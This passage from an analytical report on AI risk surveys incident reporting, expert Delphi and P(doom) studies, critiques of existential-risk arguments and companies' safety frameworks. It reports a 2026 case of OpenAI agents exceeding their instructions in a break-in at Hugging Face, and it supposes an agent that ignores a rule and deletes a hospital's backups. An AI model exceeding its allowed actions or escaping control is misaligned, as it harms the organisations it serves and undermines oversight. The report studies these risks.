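The totals depend heavily on what gets reported. Suppose that in one month criminals use AI for 100 frauds and AI agents exceed their instructions 100 times. Victims complain about the frauds, and newspapers cover 30 of them. Companies notice few of the agents' actions and disclose only three. A database built from news reports would then show ten times as many frauds as agent incidents, although the two were equally common. A rise from one year to the next might likewise reflect more harm or just more press coverage. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face only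 after Hugging Face had made it public. If Hugging Face had not disclosed it, the largest case of 2026 might be missing from the record.

The codes also suit some threat models better than others. A fraudster's fake video clearly counts as "human" and "intentional". The July attack fits "AI", and also "intentional" if pursuing a goal is enough for intent. But when two petrol stations' pricing programs keep prices high, the cause is how the programs interact, which neither "human" nor "AI" describes.

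*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) coded 777 risks described in earlier documents. In those documents, AI systems cause 51% of the risks and people cause 34%, while 35% are intentional and 37% are unintentional. These percentages reflect how often writers discuss each cause, not how much damage it does.

### A panel of 272 experts

The Delphi method asks experts for anonymous ratings, shows them one another's ratings and reasons, and lets them revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used it in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The organisers wrote to people on their list, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks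 and accepted volunteers. Of the 826 people they invited through the two channels they could track, 163 took part.

Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

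| Risk | Closest threat model | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, loss of control or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Structural, or misuse if somebody plans it | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Loss of control | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |

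The panel did not clearly rank any one threat model first. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap. The top five risks by average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. They included false information but not misalignment, although participants gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. When all participants, whatever their expertise, named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them.

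Some of these categories overlap. If a company in a race released a system that then escaped control, experts could count that one disaster under competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The overlap makes it hard to combine the panel's estimates, which give 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The panel did not estimate the combined chance, and the study warns against inferring that it is high.

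The figure for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7% when participants assumed pragmatic efforts, the largest proportional improvement. This doesn't show that races are easy to end, because the scenario assumes that governments and companies make the effort, and the usual worry about a race is that none of them will dare to.

The estimates also cover harms far less severe than extinction. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Forecasting tournaments, which used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The definitions differ too much for a direct comparison. But research on long-range forecasts has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting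 do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its risks.

### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation.

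Participants who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Only 21% of participants knew a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation.

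Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read about safety, and the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the differences in opinion. In a small experiment within the survey, participants read either one of three passages about the dangers of technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and their views hardly changed. Reading one short passage is very different from knowing a field, but the result does not support the idea that information would settle the dispute.

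The two sides were also closer than the clusters suggest. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These percentages are rough because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample.

Most of the questions concern loss of control, so they are a limited measure of views on catastrophe in general. Someone who sees AI as an obedient tool can still be very afraid of misuse, because terrorists could use such a tool. One participant wrote that the biggest misconception was to blame rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". People with such views can't specify which risks they mean when they respond to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated.

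Expert agreement is strong evidence when experts have been able to check earlier judgements against results and have reached their views separately. Weather forecasters come close to meeting both conditions. AI experts have no past AI catastrophes to check their judgements against. Many also read the same papers, and members of the Delphi panel saw each other's answers between rounds, so 272 experts may contribute far fewer than 272 independent opinions. Their agreement can still show which risks informed people consider too plausible to ignore, and their written reasons can reveal steps that others missed, but their estimates of how likely an unprecedented event is remain guesses rather than measured frequencies.

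The Delphi panel agreed more about who is vulnerable and who should act than about how severe the harms would be. It considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. On severity, participants disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is.

### The hidden assumptions of existential-risk arguments

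Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) question whether experts should give such probabilities. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two academic databases in September 2024. Many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable number tied loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Calculated probabilities and dates were common. The reviewers think such numbers make guesses look precise and quick action seem necessary.

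Their most useful complaint is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, institutions or politics on which any future AI depends. Most took growing capability for granted. In one exception, David Thorstad argued that limited resources and the laws of physics would slow AI's growth. In another, Leggett compared an uncontrollable AI to a corporate economy that already pursues a single goal, the return on capital. Leggett was describing what this report calls a structural risk.

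Bareis and colleagues admit that they missed work outside these databases. This is a serious gap because, as they note, blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their search also required phrases such as "existential risk" or "rogue AI", so it would have missed many technical papers on how systems learn to cheat. The loss-of-control argument requires goal-directed behaviour, which researchers can observe, but not consciousness.

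The events of July 2026 partly support both sides. Whether OpenAI's agents were conscious made no difference to Hugging Face. But the attack also depended on faulty software and a missed warning, the kind of practical conditions that Bareis and colleagues want people to study.

### Do remote scenarios distract from present harm?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divides AI risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself. He lists the current impact of the speculative risks as "None observed". He argues that talk of them diverts money and political attention, helps dominant companies present themselves as the only safe developers, and leads the public to accept present harm as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

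The two groups are harder to separate than this suggests. The entry for lost jobs, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a forecast. Bias in a deployed system is easier to observe than the permanent loss of democracy, but concentrated power could lead to either. The objection therefore counts mainly against giving priority to loss of control. It gives some support to the structural threat model, although that model's worst outcomes are equally remote.

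El Louadi also argues that sixty years without runaway self-improvement should make us sceptical of it, but for most of those years computers could not write useful programs, so their failure to improve themselves is weak evidence about systems that can. El Louadi sees evidence of diminishing returns in a well-known knowledge test, where annual gains shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while spending rose, but those gains had to shrink as scores approached 100%.

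Some of this evidence has since changed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate that work. People supervised it, so this is not runaway improvement, but they no longer control every step as closely as El Louadi described. The July attack also showed that misaligned conduct can harm an outside company, which had previously been speculation. The link to permanent catastrophe is still speculative.

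*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured worry right after participants read the headlines, so they could not show how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their grants, where time or money spent on one problem is unavailable for another.

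Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly work separately. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics, which has focused on injustice and present harm, and half from AI safety, which has focused on what future systems might do. A language model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Only 32 attacked the other side, and 59 tried to connect the two. Disengagement need not be hostile, since a paper on bias in lending may have no reason to mention AI takeover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found shared concerns about transparency and weak governance. For instance, a rule that let outsiders inspect a company's systems could help expose both a biased lender and an agent that cheats.

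### Which risks the safety rules cover

Developers' safety policies cover weapons but generally not races or concentrated power, which experts also rate as serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of twelve companies. Nine monitor two to four areas of risk, typically some of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most do not explain why they left others out, and none commits to a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk.

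The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similar. It names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also tells them to look for other large-scale risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but largely leaves each company to identify them.

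Both lists favour risks that a company can test on its own model. This is partly sensible, because no company can set a safety threshold for its competitors' behaviour. But the selection rules can exclude gradual harm before anyone has assessed it. OpenAI and Meta include a risk if it is, among other things, plausible, measurable, severe and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow loss of human influence is hard to measure and not instantaneous, and by the time it is irremediable, it is too late to act. Cohere is unusual in giving a reason based on evidence. It leaves out autonomy and self-replication because it considers the studies of those risks immature. The 2026 incidents have weakened that reason for leaving out autonomy.

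A company can name a risk without being ready for it. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Plans against loss of control were especially thin and often just listed research topics. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on every point would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods. The scores measure what the policies promise, not what companies do, and some policies have changed since, including Anthropic's. The assessors work for SaferAI, which had helped write the policy that came third.

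Competition can weaken a company's policy even if the policy never mentions competition. Several companies judge their risk relative to what competitors have released. If each will accept as much danger as the least careful of the others, one company can lower the standard for all of them while every policy stays in force. Expert opinion and the theory of races both suggest that this problem matters. To prevent it, governments would have to set a common minimum standard, or companies would have to agree on one that outsiders can check.

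### How the diagnosis changes the remedy

Suppose that an AI agent deletes a hospital's backups, and the hospital loses its patient records for a week. The right response depends on why the agent did it:

- A criminal may have taken over the agent. The hospital then needs stronger access controls, and the police need to find the criminal. Making the agent more obedient would not help, because it obeyed.
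- The agent may have had orders to cut storage costs and ignored a rule against deleting backups. Its developer should then change how it trains the agent, and the hospital should take away its permission to delete files.
- The hospital may have dismissed the technician who used to approve deletions because cheaper competitors had done the same. A new director would face the same pressure, so the remedy is a rule or a liability law that applies to every hospital.
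- A second AI system may have checked the deletion and made the same mistake as the agent. The hospital then needs a check that does not share the agent's errors, and a third copy of the same model would add almost nothing.
- The managers may have let the technician go because they expected AI to take over the job within a year. They could have avoided the loss by keeping the post until the system had passed a trial.

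An investigator might find several of these causes and would probably need weeks to work out how much each mattered. A copy of the records that no agent can access would have limited the damage in all five cases, so the hospital could reasonably buy that first.
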